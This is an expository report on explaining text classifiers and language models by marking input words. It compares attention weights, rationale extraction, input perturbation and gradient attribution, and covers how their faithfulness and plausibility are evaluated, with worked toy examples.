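# Attention, Rationales, Perturbation and Attribution: Four Ways to Explain a Text Model by Its Input, and Whom They Serve

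## Explaining a text model by marking its input

A text model is a program, nowadays almost always a neural network, that takes in text and returns a label, a score or more text. It computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and inspecting them tells a person almost nothing about why a particular film review was labelled "positive". A common way to explain the output is to mark the words in the review that mattered to it, using a darker shade for words that mattered more. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) counted 29 papers out of 50 that explained a model by the importance of its features, which in text are often words.

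In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) sort the many ways of finding the words to mark into four families: attention weights, extracted rationales, input perturbation and attribution. They conclude that attribution is mainly a diagnostic tool for deep-learning experts. Whether they are right depends on how faithful the marks are to the model, how plausible they look to people, and how comprehensible they are to a given reader.

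### What goes in and what comes out

Before a language model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the embeddings as rows of a matrix, with one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a stack of layers updates these lists step by step. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) explains that these updates add information about neighboring tokens to each token's representation.

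At the top of the stack the model produces one raw number, called a logit, for each possible output. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In a text classifier the possible outputs are labels. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use the example of a review line that praises the year's best comedy, to which a sentiment classifier gives a probability of 0.91 for "positive". In a generative language model the possible outputs are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the probabilities concern which token comes next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

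P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Madsen and colleagues point out that a set of importance scores can explain only one number, the output for one class at one time step. One explanation is therefore enough for a label on a review, but a 200-token reply needs 200, and even these may miss how the steps depend on each other. Most of the methods were developed on classifiers, where this problem does not arise.

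Many methods work with log-odds or logits instead of probabilities. The log-odds of an output with probability p is s = ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when p is one half, positive above that and negative below, and it has no upper or lower limit. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), converts log-odds back to probability. The choice of scale can change an explanation, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability a lot near 0.5 and very little near 0 or 1. Increasing the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, but increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993.

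The last basic concept is the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that number changes very slightly. Words cannot change very slightly, so researchers take the gradient with respect to the embedding, whose numbers can vary smoothly. They then reduce the slopes for each token to a single score.

### One output or the whole model, built in or computed afterwards

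An explanation is local if it gives the reasons for one output, and global if it explains the whole logic of the model. A decision tree is the usual example of a globally interpretable model, because a person can follow its branches for any input. Marking words in the input gives a local explanation, so the marks on one review may not apply to the next, even if it contains the same words. Most research on explaining text models is about local explanations, including 46 of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed. Madsen and colleagues add an intermediate kind, the class explanation, which summarizes how a model handles one label across many inputs.

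Explanations also differ in when they arise. A post-hoc explanation comes from an extra computation after the model has produced its output. LIME, a well-known post-hoc method from 2016, removes random sets of words from a text, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It needs no access to the inside of the model. A built-in explanation, such as attention weights, comes from the same computation as the output.

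Madsen and colleagues warn against trusting explanations more because they are built into the model. They argue that the claim that a model is interpretable by design has to be verified, and that attempts to verify it for attention have reached contradictory results. Post-hoc methods have the practical advantage of leaving the model's accuracy unchanged, but critics reply that nobody should expect a true explanation from a model that was not designed to be explained. The distinction between the two kinds of method is not sharp, and Danilevsky and colleagues list gradients under both post-hoc and self-explaining methods.

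### Four families, and other ways to divide the field

Luo and colleagues discuss their four families under the heading of feature importance. Elsewhere in the survey they cover free-text explanations, which a model writes in its own words, and probing, which examines a model's internal states. The families work as follows:

- Attention weights are the shares that a model gives to different tokens when it averages over their representations, and the method takes a large share as a sign of importance.
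- Rationale extraction selects a subset of the input text, preferably a short and coherent phrase, that should lead to the same prediction as the full text.
- Input perturbation deletes, masks or replaces tokens and measures how the output changes.
- Attribution passes gradients, or shares of the output score known as relevance, back through the network until every input token has a score.

This division goes by how the marks come about. Other surveys use other principles, and the same method lands in different places.

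Danilevsky and colleagues distinguish an explanation's technique from the operation that enables it and from the way a user sees it. They class attention, gradients and perturbation as operations. Attention and gradients are mostly used for the feature importance technique, while perturbation is mainly used for surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complex one. Madsen and colleagues sort methods by what they communicate to a person, so all methods that mark input tokens share one row of their scheme. The columns show what information each method needs.

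Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) sort explanation methods into five families in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. Four contain methods from the list above, with extracted rationales under "self-explanatory models". The other explains an output by pointing to similar training examples. The three authors object to the label "saliency methods", which is often used for gradient-based methods. They argue that saliency describes only the form of an explanation (importance scores on input features), and that methods in any of the five families can produce such scores.

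| Survey | Attention weights | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | a family of their own | attribution | input perturbation |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | feature importance | mainly feature importance | surrogate model |
| Madsen and colleagues | input features, intrinsic | input features, post-hoc | input features, post-hoc |
| Lyu and colleagues | model-internal structures | backpropagation | counterfactual intervention |

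These divisions suit different questions, and none is the correct one. Sorting by computation, as Luo and co-authors do, is probably better for checking whether the marks accurately reflect the model, because each computation can go wrong in its own way. The grouping by Madsen and co-authors better suits the person who looks at the marks, since a lay reader sees shaded words and cannot tell whether a gradient or a deletion produced them. If one family of methods serves such readers better than another, it must be because of which words it picks and how it presents them.

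The four families also overlap. Scores from any of them can be turned into a rationale by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. Lyu and colleagues describe 2020 work by Jain and co-authors that takes candidate rationales from existing post-hoc methods in this way, which avoids a difficult search. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and treats masking tokens as essentially the same as extracting rationales, since both locate the important tokens. The procedures differ, however. In a typical rationale system, the predicting component receives only the extracted words, whereas perturbation examines a model that had the full text.

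Other methods combine two families from the start. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes AtMan, which perturbs the model's attention scores rather than the words, and methods that weight attention by gradients. Some placements within the fourfold division are also debatable. Luo and colleagues classify a method that removes unimportant words one after another as perturbation, although it uses gradients to decide which words are unimportant. They classify as attribution a method that scores words from the hidden states of a recurrent network, an older type of model that processes a text in sequence.

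### Two senses of "attribution"

The word "attribution" causes more confusion than any of these borderline cases. In its wide sense it covers nearly every method that gives scores to parts of the input. An influential source for this usage is Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who defined a class of "additive feature attribution methods". A method belongs to the class if its explanation has the form

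g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here each z is 1 if a feature, such as a word, is present and 0 if it is absent. Each φ is the amount of the output that the method credits to that feature, and φ₀ is the output when no feature is present. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods fit this form, including LIME and two methods that work backwards through the network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Their own method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. One version, Kernel SHAP, estimates these values by perturbation, switching features on and off, while another, Deep SHAP, passes them back through the layers.

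The wide sense of "attribution" is common today. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features, whatever the method. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) places perturbation, gradients and surrogate models such as LIME under feature attribution but classifies attention separately. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also counts attention weights as attribution.

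Some authors divide the methods differently. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, uses "feature attribution" for methods that mask the input, such as SHAP, and lists gradient-based attribution separately. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) goes beyond the input and traces outputs to a model's internal representations and weights.

From here on, "attribution" means only importance scores computed by passing gradients or relevance back through the network. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are attribution methods in this narrow sense, while LIME and Kernel SHAP count as input perturbation. The narrow sense matters for the claim about experts because Luo and co-authors made that claim about attribution in contrast to perturbation, and in the wide sense it would cover LIME too.

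The narrow family can also be treated as one group for a mathematical reason. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) cites a result by Ancona and co-authors that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and the product of gradient and input are all modified forms of gradient backpropagation. A few methods are still borderline. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), Gradient Shapley approximates Shapley values by combining gradients at several points between a neutral baseline and the actual input. This report classes it as attribution because it relies on gradients.

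### A toy model for the phrase "not bad"

Negation makes it hard to say what a single word contributes. Luo and colleagues give the example of "not", which helps make "The movie is not good" negative but does not do the same in "The weather is not bad". A very small model is enough to show the difficulty, and a reader can check each method on it by hand.

The toy model is a sentiment classifier for the phrase "not bad". Let n be 1 if the word "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let b do the same for "bad". The log-odds of "positive" are

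s = −n − 2b + 4nb

The sigmoid function turns s into the probability of "positive". Four inputs are possible:

| Input | n | b | Log-odds s | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |
| "bad" | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.119 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.731 |

"Not" and "bad" each lower the score on their own, and if their effects added up, "not bad" would score −3. The term 4nb adds 4 only when both words are present, which brings the score to +1 and makes "not bad" mild praise, as it is in English.

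Sarpong and Commey call a table of this kind a value function, a rule that assigns a prediction to every subset of the features. For a real model, a researcher has to decide what the absence of a word means. They may replace the word with a fixed reference or average the model's output over many possible replacements, and the resulting values can differ. The toy model avoids this question because its formula defines the output when a word is missing. The formula also gives a value when n and b are between 0 and 1, so the model has a gradient, even though a word in an actual text is either present or absent.

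## Faithfulness, plausibility and comprehensibility

Researchers often run faithfulness, plausibility and comprehensibility together, although an explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

### Definitions

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The definition of faithfulness is loose, because nobody has an agreed way to write down the reasoning process of a neural network or to compare two of them. In practice, they found, tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions:

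- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and all of them have counterexamples. Lyu and colleagues counter the model assumption by pointing out that many sorting algorithms return the same list by different steps. They also imagine a model that recognizes a cat by its body in one picture and by its ears in a nearly identical one, which would violate the prediction assumption. The toy model violates the linearity assumption because "bad" lowers the score on its own but raises it after "not".

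An explanation is also simpler than the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic will find inputs where it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. People can also differ for reasons other than expertise. Annotators of hate speech, for example, may interpret the same post differently and give different reasons for their labels.

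Comprehensibility comes before any question of agreement. Luo and colleagues call an explanation comprehensible if its end user can understand it, and add that there is no common standard for this. They suggest looking at how much the user has to process, how well the user can predict the model's output from the explanation, and how understandable its individual features are. Shaded words do well on the first and third of these, because users usually know the words. The shading is less clear, since a dark "bad" could mean that the word pushed the output towards "positive", that it pushed the other way, or only that it mattered.

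Luo and colleagues list four aspects of interpretability: faithfulness, stability (similar explanations for similar inputs), comprehensibility and trustworthiness. They don't treat plausibility separately, but mention in a footnote that other authors sometimes use the term for trustworthiness. Trust differs slightly from plausibility because it is an attitude towards a method and can arise regardless of what an explanation contains. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes trust a decision merely because an explanation comes with it. They also combine two properties, defining a plausible explanation as one that is both understandable and convincing. The distinction between understanding an explanation and being convinced by it matters particularly for lay readers, who may misread marks and still find them convincing.

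### Explanations that meet one criterion and fail another

If a sentiment classifier relies on the words "the" and "a", a faithful explanation of it will look absurd. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which researchers built such classifiers on purpose. They first gave reviews random labels, so that the original words no longer predicted the labels. They then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. Any model that beats chance on these data must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to mark them even if the review also contains "awesome".

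However, absurd marks do not prove that the model is odd, because the explanation may be at fault. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report cases where a gradient method marked "a" in a film review but not adjectives such as "gorgeous". In the four cases they examined, keeping the marked words never preserved the prediction better than keeping the same number of randomly chosen words, so the marks were unfaithful as well as absurd.

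The opposite case is a convincing explanation that is wrong about how the model works. Lyu and colleagues note that it is easy to produce one by asking people which words they would go by and presenting their answer as the model's reasons. Such an explanation would match human reasoning perfectly and have nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case here.

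Jacovi and Goldberg also imagined a system whose explanations are easy to read but can be both implausible and unfaithful. It shades random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The shaded punctuation would convince nobody, and none of the shading reflects what the model did. Users would still make better decisions, because they would learn to distrust outputs with shaded punctuation. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

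Lyu and colleagues use a printout of all the model's weights as their extreme case, the opposite of this readable heat map. The printout is perfectly faithful, but no reader could use it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also want tests to ignore the correct label, since a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes. Most researchers have turned to automated tests.

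### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common tests delete words and measure what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, published a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and proposed two measures of faithfulness to go with it. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the marked words. Then

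comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness means that removing the marked words substantially lowers the probability of the model's prediction. Sufficiency is low when the marked words alone give nearly the same probability as the full text. Either number can be negative if the altered text raises the probability. Luo and colleagues warn that comprehensiveness is unrelated to comprehensibility.

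For the toy model's label "positive" on "not bad", the measures come out as follows:

| Marked words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.731 − 0.119 = 0.612 | 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 |
| "bad" | 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 | 0.731 − 0.119 = 0.612 |
| both | 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231 | 0.731 − 0.731 = 0 |

Removing both words lowers the output less than removing either one, because the model returns to 0.5 when it has no words. Comprehensiveness therefore ranks "not" alone as the best explanation and both words together as the worst, while sufficiency gives the two together a perfect score. The measures disagree because the effect of each word depends on the other. A large drop after deleting "not" shows that the output depended on "not" while "bad" was present, but it does not show that "bad" had no effect.

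Sufficiency also has a loophole, since marking the entire text always gives a score of 0. Scores can therefore be compared meaningfully only at a fixed number of marked words. DeYoung and colleagues set this number for each dataset to the average length of the passages that people marked.

### Deletion curves and flipped decisions

Any fixed number of words is somewhat arbitrary, so many researchers delete words step by step instead. They rank the tokens by importance score, delete the highest first and plot the probability after each step. If pₖ is the probability after step k of K equal steps, the area under this deletion curve is

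area = (1/K) × [(p₀ + p₁)/2 + (p₁ + p₂)/2 + … + (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2], with the last k equal to K

A small area means that the probability fell early, as it should if the top-ranked tokens were the important ones. Deleting "not" first in the toy model gives the probabilities 0.731, 0.119 and 0.5, and an area of 0.367. Deleting "bad" first gives 0.731, 0.269 and 0.5, and an area of 0.442, so ranking "not" above "bad" scores better. An insertion curve starts from the emptied text and restores the top-ranked tokens first, so a large area is better.

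DeYoung and colleagues use a close relative, the area over the perturbation curve. They delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and average the drops in probability:

AOPC = 1/(B + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without the top tokens up to bin k)], for k = 0 to B

Here B is the number of bins, five in their case, and bin 0 deletes nothing. A higher value is better.

To draw a deletion curve for generated text, a researcher first needs a single score for the whole reply. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the exponential of the average log-probability of the reply's tokens, which keeps long and short replies comparable. It then rescales the curve to run from 1 for the intact input to 0 for the fully altered one, and does not let it rise again after it falls. The rescaling assumes that the score falls steadily as more of the input is deleted. Negation can violate this assumption. In the toy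 model, deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.119, and then deleting "bad" raises it to 0.5, so the rescaled value after the first deletion is −1.65, far outside the intended range.

Other tests consider only whether the predicted label changes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey that still describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as widely adopted, lists two of them. One checks whether deleting the most important token flips the label, and the other measures the fraction of tokens that must be deleted to flip it. These tests can contradict the probability-based ones. Luo and colleagues cite a comparison in which the fraction-of-tokens test and sufficiency gave opposite results for LIME on the same dataset.

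### Overlap with words that people marked

Plausibility has its own automatic measure. Researchers ask people to highlight the words that justify a label, then compare these with the words that a method marks. For a marked set A and a human set H, the overlap is

IOU = (number of words in both A and H) / (number of words in A or H)

DeYoung and colleagues count a marked passage as a match if its overlap with a human-marked one is above 0.5. They also compute precision (the share of the method's marked words that people marked too), recall (the share of human-marked words that the method marked too) and F1, which combines the two. If a person highlights "not bad" and a method marks only "not", the overlap is exactly 0.5, so the passage does not count as a match. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.667. For methods that give every token a score, they vary the cut-off between marked and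 unmarked tokens and compute the area under the precision-recall curve.

The human markings are an unreliable standard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, agreement between annotators in ERASER ranged from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for fact-checking. Some of the original annotators stopped once they had marked enough evidence to justify the label, so a method that found more evidence would score lower on precision. DeYoung and colleagues had to collect fuller markings for several datasets. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to relying on a single reference explanation when a task is ambiguous or subjective.

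High overlap doesn't indicate faithfulness either. Basu and Chakraborty compared overlap with a deletion-based score for three language models, using about 400 examples per model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for every model. Their samples were large enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 most of the time, so they could have missed a weak correlation but not a strong one.

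### Simulatability

A person who has understood an explanation should be able to say what the model will do. In forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and the explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. Both tests use the same score:

simulatability gain = (share of correct predictions with the explanation) − (share without it)

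"Correct" here means that the person named the model's output, even if the model was wrong.

The counterfactual version is harder. In "not bad", deleting either word lowers the probability of "positive", so a deletion-based method would shade both words as support for "positive". A reader who sees the shading would correctly predict "positive" for the full phrase. The same reader might well also predict "positive" for "bad" alone, although the model gives that label a probability of only 0.119.

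Another weakness of forward simulation is that an explanation can reveal the answer, in the extreme case by simply being the label. Lyu and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to compute the gain separately for explanations that leak the label and those that do not, then average the two. The other is to show explanations only while the simulator is learning about the model and withhold them in the test. Lyu and colleagues add that a poor result with human simulators could mean either that the explanation was unfaithful or that people did not find it plausible. People also find it hard to set aside their own view of the right answer. Simulatability thus mixes all three criteria, though it probably comes closest to measuring comprehensibility.

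### Inputs the model never met in training

A deletion test may reduce a film review to the words "gorgeous seductive". The model never trained on such text, so its output may be a poor guide to how it handles normal reviews. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an example in which every explanation has this problem. BERT, a language model with a special mask token, is trained to label single words by sentiment. Each label is then explained by comparing the model's output for the word with its output for the mask, which never occurred in the sentiment data. The output for the mask depends largely on the network's design and the random numbers from which training started. The score for "awful" is therefore partly accidental, though people take it to reflect what the model learned from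 data.

How a word is removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words from texts in five ways: deleting them, replacing them with the mask token, setting their embeddings to zero, blocking the model's attention to them, and averaging over likely replacements. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroed embeddings than with the mask token.

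Their remedy is to train the model on reduced texts from the start. For every training text they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on reduced inputs and nearly erased the differences between most ways of removing words. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by about 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. According to the paper's supplement, the largest loss was about 1.5 points, on reports of medical trials, and the fact-checking models lost no accuracy.

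The scores of explanations changed much more. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the sets of words with the best scores. The best comprehensiveness they found was lower for the specially trained models on every dataset, by up to 24 points, and sufficiency was worse by 17 points on one dataset. They think high scores are easy to reach on unfamiliar inputs, because it takes little to push a model's probability to 0 or 1 on text unlike anything it has seen. This is likely, but the comparison cannot fully establish it, because a model trained on fragments is a different model and may rely on different words. Lyu and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier remedy from image research, which deletes the important features from the training data and retrains the model.

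Hase and colleagues also defend deletion tests against critics who argued that one cannot tell whether a drop in performance comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the input. They reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. How the model would have behaved if such inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model. The drop may still not mean what people take it to mean.

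### Making familiar deletions part of the definition

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include the remedy in their definition of faithfulness. Importance scores are faithful, for a given set of interventions and a tolerance, if they meet two conditions. "Agreement" requires the scores to predict the observed effects of the interventions to within the tolerance. "Validity" requires the interventions to be of a kind that the model was trained on or explicitly trained to handle. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so masked words are a kind of input it was trained on. They score a token by how much the output's logit falls when they replace that token with the mask.

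By this definition, most deletion tests on ordinary language models do not measure faithfulness, because a model trained only to predict the next token of complete texts has not learned to treat a word as absent. The definition settles how to test faithfulness in models built like Steerling-8B but leaves open how to test it in others.

Validity alone is also not enough. The toy model has a defined output for every missing word, so deleting words from its input is valid. Removing "not" lowers the log-odds by 3, and removing "bad" lowers them by 2. Adding these scores predicts a fall of 5 when both words are removed, but the actual fall is 1. The scores are exact for single deletions but off by 4 for the pair, so whether they meet the agreement condition depends on which interventions the definition includes.

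### Comparing with random words and equal amounts of text

For ordinary models, researchers have tried to make deletion tests fairer. Deleting words nearly always damages the output, so a high comprehensiveness score means little without a comparison to random deletions. DeYoung and colleagues already reported scores for random rankings, averaged over ten runs. On one dataset of multiple-choice questions, random rankings scored 0.072 for comprehensiveness, and rankings by attention weights scored only 0.080.

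Basu and Chakraborty turn this comparison into a statistical test. They keep the top 20 percent of tokens, remove or replace the others, and compute how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with marked words kept − score for empty input) / (score for full input − score for empty input)

They then repeat this for 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. In their worked example, a model scores a review at 0.78, the empty input at 0.50 and the two words "gorgeous seductive" at 0.72. Retention is therefore 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If the marked words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 percent.

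They ran every test twice, once deleting the unmarked words and once replacing them with words from other texts, excluding any that would hint at the label. Across seven language models and four English datasets, the two versions sometimes gave opposite results. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights in a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement mostly gave the higher rates. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than random words, which raw scores would not have shown.

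Basu and Chakraborty admit that filling gaps with stray words also produces odd text, so neither version is the true one. They advise reporting both and treating agreement as the evidence. The two versions did agree in a few cases where the answer was fairly clear beforehand. For attention, switching versions changed whether a result counted as positive or negative evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* likewise recommends comparing methods only under identical deletions.

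A subtler unfairness affects tests that delete words by chance. In these "soft" tests, a token with an importance score of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of staying in the text, which avoids a hard cut-off between important and unimportant words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can gain from handing out high scores. Suppose one method scores two words 0.8 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.4 and 0.2. The ranking is identical, but the first method keeps twice as much text on average. Huang and Chan correct this by raising all scores s₁ to sₘ to a power α, chosen so that

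(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

where π is a share of retained text that is the same for every method. They then repeat the test for values of π between 0 and 1.

### Models that can answer without the words

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that deletion tests are unreliable for large language models, because such a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. They mention models that still predict a sentiment after all the sentiment-bearing words are deleted. Deletion can also cause behavior unrelated to the deleted words, such as a refusal to answer, and some models change their output when a comma is removed. They discuss explanations that a model writes about itself, but the objection applies equally to explanations that shade words in the input.

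They concede that such a result can be informative. If an explanation credits certain words and the output stays the same without them, the explanation may simply be wrong. This seems right for a model that ignored the words. But the test is misleading if the model used the words when they were present and guessed from memory once they were removed. The same problem can arise when a review contains two clues and either would be enough, because deleting one changes nothing even if the model used both. An unchanged output therefore shows that the marked words were not necessary, but not that the model did not use them.

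Lyu and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of deletion tests, which use one explanation method, input perturbation, as the ground truth for judging all others. Under some conditions, AOPC reduces to scoring each word by deleting it alone. Deletion tests therefore favor explanation methods that also work by deletion.

### Tests that do not depend on deletion

Lyu and colleagues recommend, among other evaluations, tests in which the right answer is known, and they leave deletion tests off their list. In the reviews with planted articles, for example, the model must be using "the" and "a", so a method that fails to mark them is unfaithful in that case. Another option is to apply a method to a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree. A cruder check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers, which should change the explanation. These tests can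 only rule methods out, because a method that finds a planted article may still fail on the subtler cues in real text.

They also recommend predicting the model's output from the explanation, either by a fixed rule or with another model acting as the reader. Language models have made the second option cheap, and they could replace the human participants who make simulatability studies expensive. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested how well this works. They used four fairly small open language models as simulators to predict the labels a classifier would give to new texts. The simulators received explanations only for example texts, not for the test texts, so an explanation could not directly reveal the answer.

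The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the labels. They must therefore have reproduced at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both. Adding explanations brought small gains for three of the four simulators and none for the fourth. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, but do not claim that the explanations go unused. The gains were clearest for sets of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is difficult.

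Hiding the label names should prevent this shortcut, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which label is which. When the labels were only "Class 1" and "Class 2", the best-scoring explanation was a dummy that Poché and colleagues had added as a check. It gave the predicted class, which revealed which hidden label stood for "surgeon" and which for "dentist", but nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a dummy in every study with hidden labels, and drawing more of the test texts from the classifier's mistakes, where knowing the right answer doesn't help the simulator predict the classifier's output.

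## Attention weights

Attention weights require the least extra computation of the four methods, because the model already computes them to produce its output. They also look like an explanation, since each token gets a weight and the weights add up to 1. Many researchers presented them as the reasons for an output, until several papers in 2019 tested whether they were.

### How a model computes them

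An attention layer updates the representation of one token by adding information from the others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, set out the computation for transformers. Slightly simplified, it has four steps:

1. Three learned matrices turn the representations into new lists of numbers. The token that the layer is updating gets a query, q. Every token j in the text gets a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ.
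2. The layer compares the query with each key by a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then divides by √d, where d is the length of the lists.
3. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights: αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / [exp(q·k₁/√d) + … + exp(q·kₙ/√d)].
4. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results: output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ.

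The weights depend only on the query and the keys. They show how much of each value goes into the sum, but not what the value contains or how large it is.

A review that consists of the word "awful" and a full stop is enough to show why this matters. Suppose that d is 4 and that the dot products are 2.77 for the full stop and 0 for "awful". Dividing by √4 gives about 1.39 and 0, the exponentials are 4 and 1, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that the output layer just adds up what it receives, so that each value has a fixed effect on the log-odds of "positive" per unit of weight:

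| Token | Weight | Effect of the value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "awful" | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 |

The log-odds are −0.52, which is a probability of 0.373, so the model labels the review negative. "Awful" is the whole reason for that label, but a heatmap of the weights would shade the full stop four times as dark. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a value vector of length 1.

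### From weights to a heatmap

Older text classifiers often had a single attention layer that produced one weight per word, so the weights could be drawn directly as a heatmap. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention mechanisms, called heads, that run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so a text of 122 tokens, the average length in the data that Kobayashi and co-authors used, has about 2.1 million attention weights, but a heatmap with one value per token can show only 122 values.

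To reduce the attention weights to one score per token, researchers usually keep only the weights that most directly affect the output. In a BERT classifier, these belong to a special token at the start of the text, whose final representation goes to the output layer. In a generative model, they belong to the position from which the model predicts the next token. Researchers then average over the heads, and either average over the layers or keep only one. Huang and Chan, for example, use the last layer as their baseline for raw attention.

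Averaging attention over heads can hide a head that matters. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. Words that reveal gender, such as "she" and "Mr.", received 13.9 percent of the attention on average across the heads, but 99.7 percent in the head that gave them the most.

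Depth also makes attention weights harder to interpret. After a few layers, the representation at the position of "bad" also contains information about "not" and the rest of the sentence, so a large weight on that position is no longer a large weight on the word itself. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found that the weights in a six-layer transformer were nearly uniform above the third layer.

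### Agreement with other importance scores

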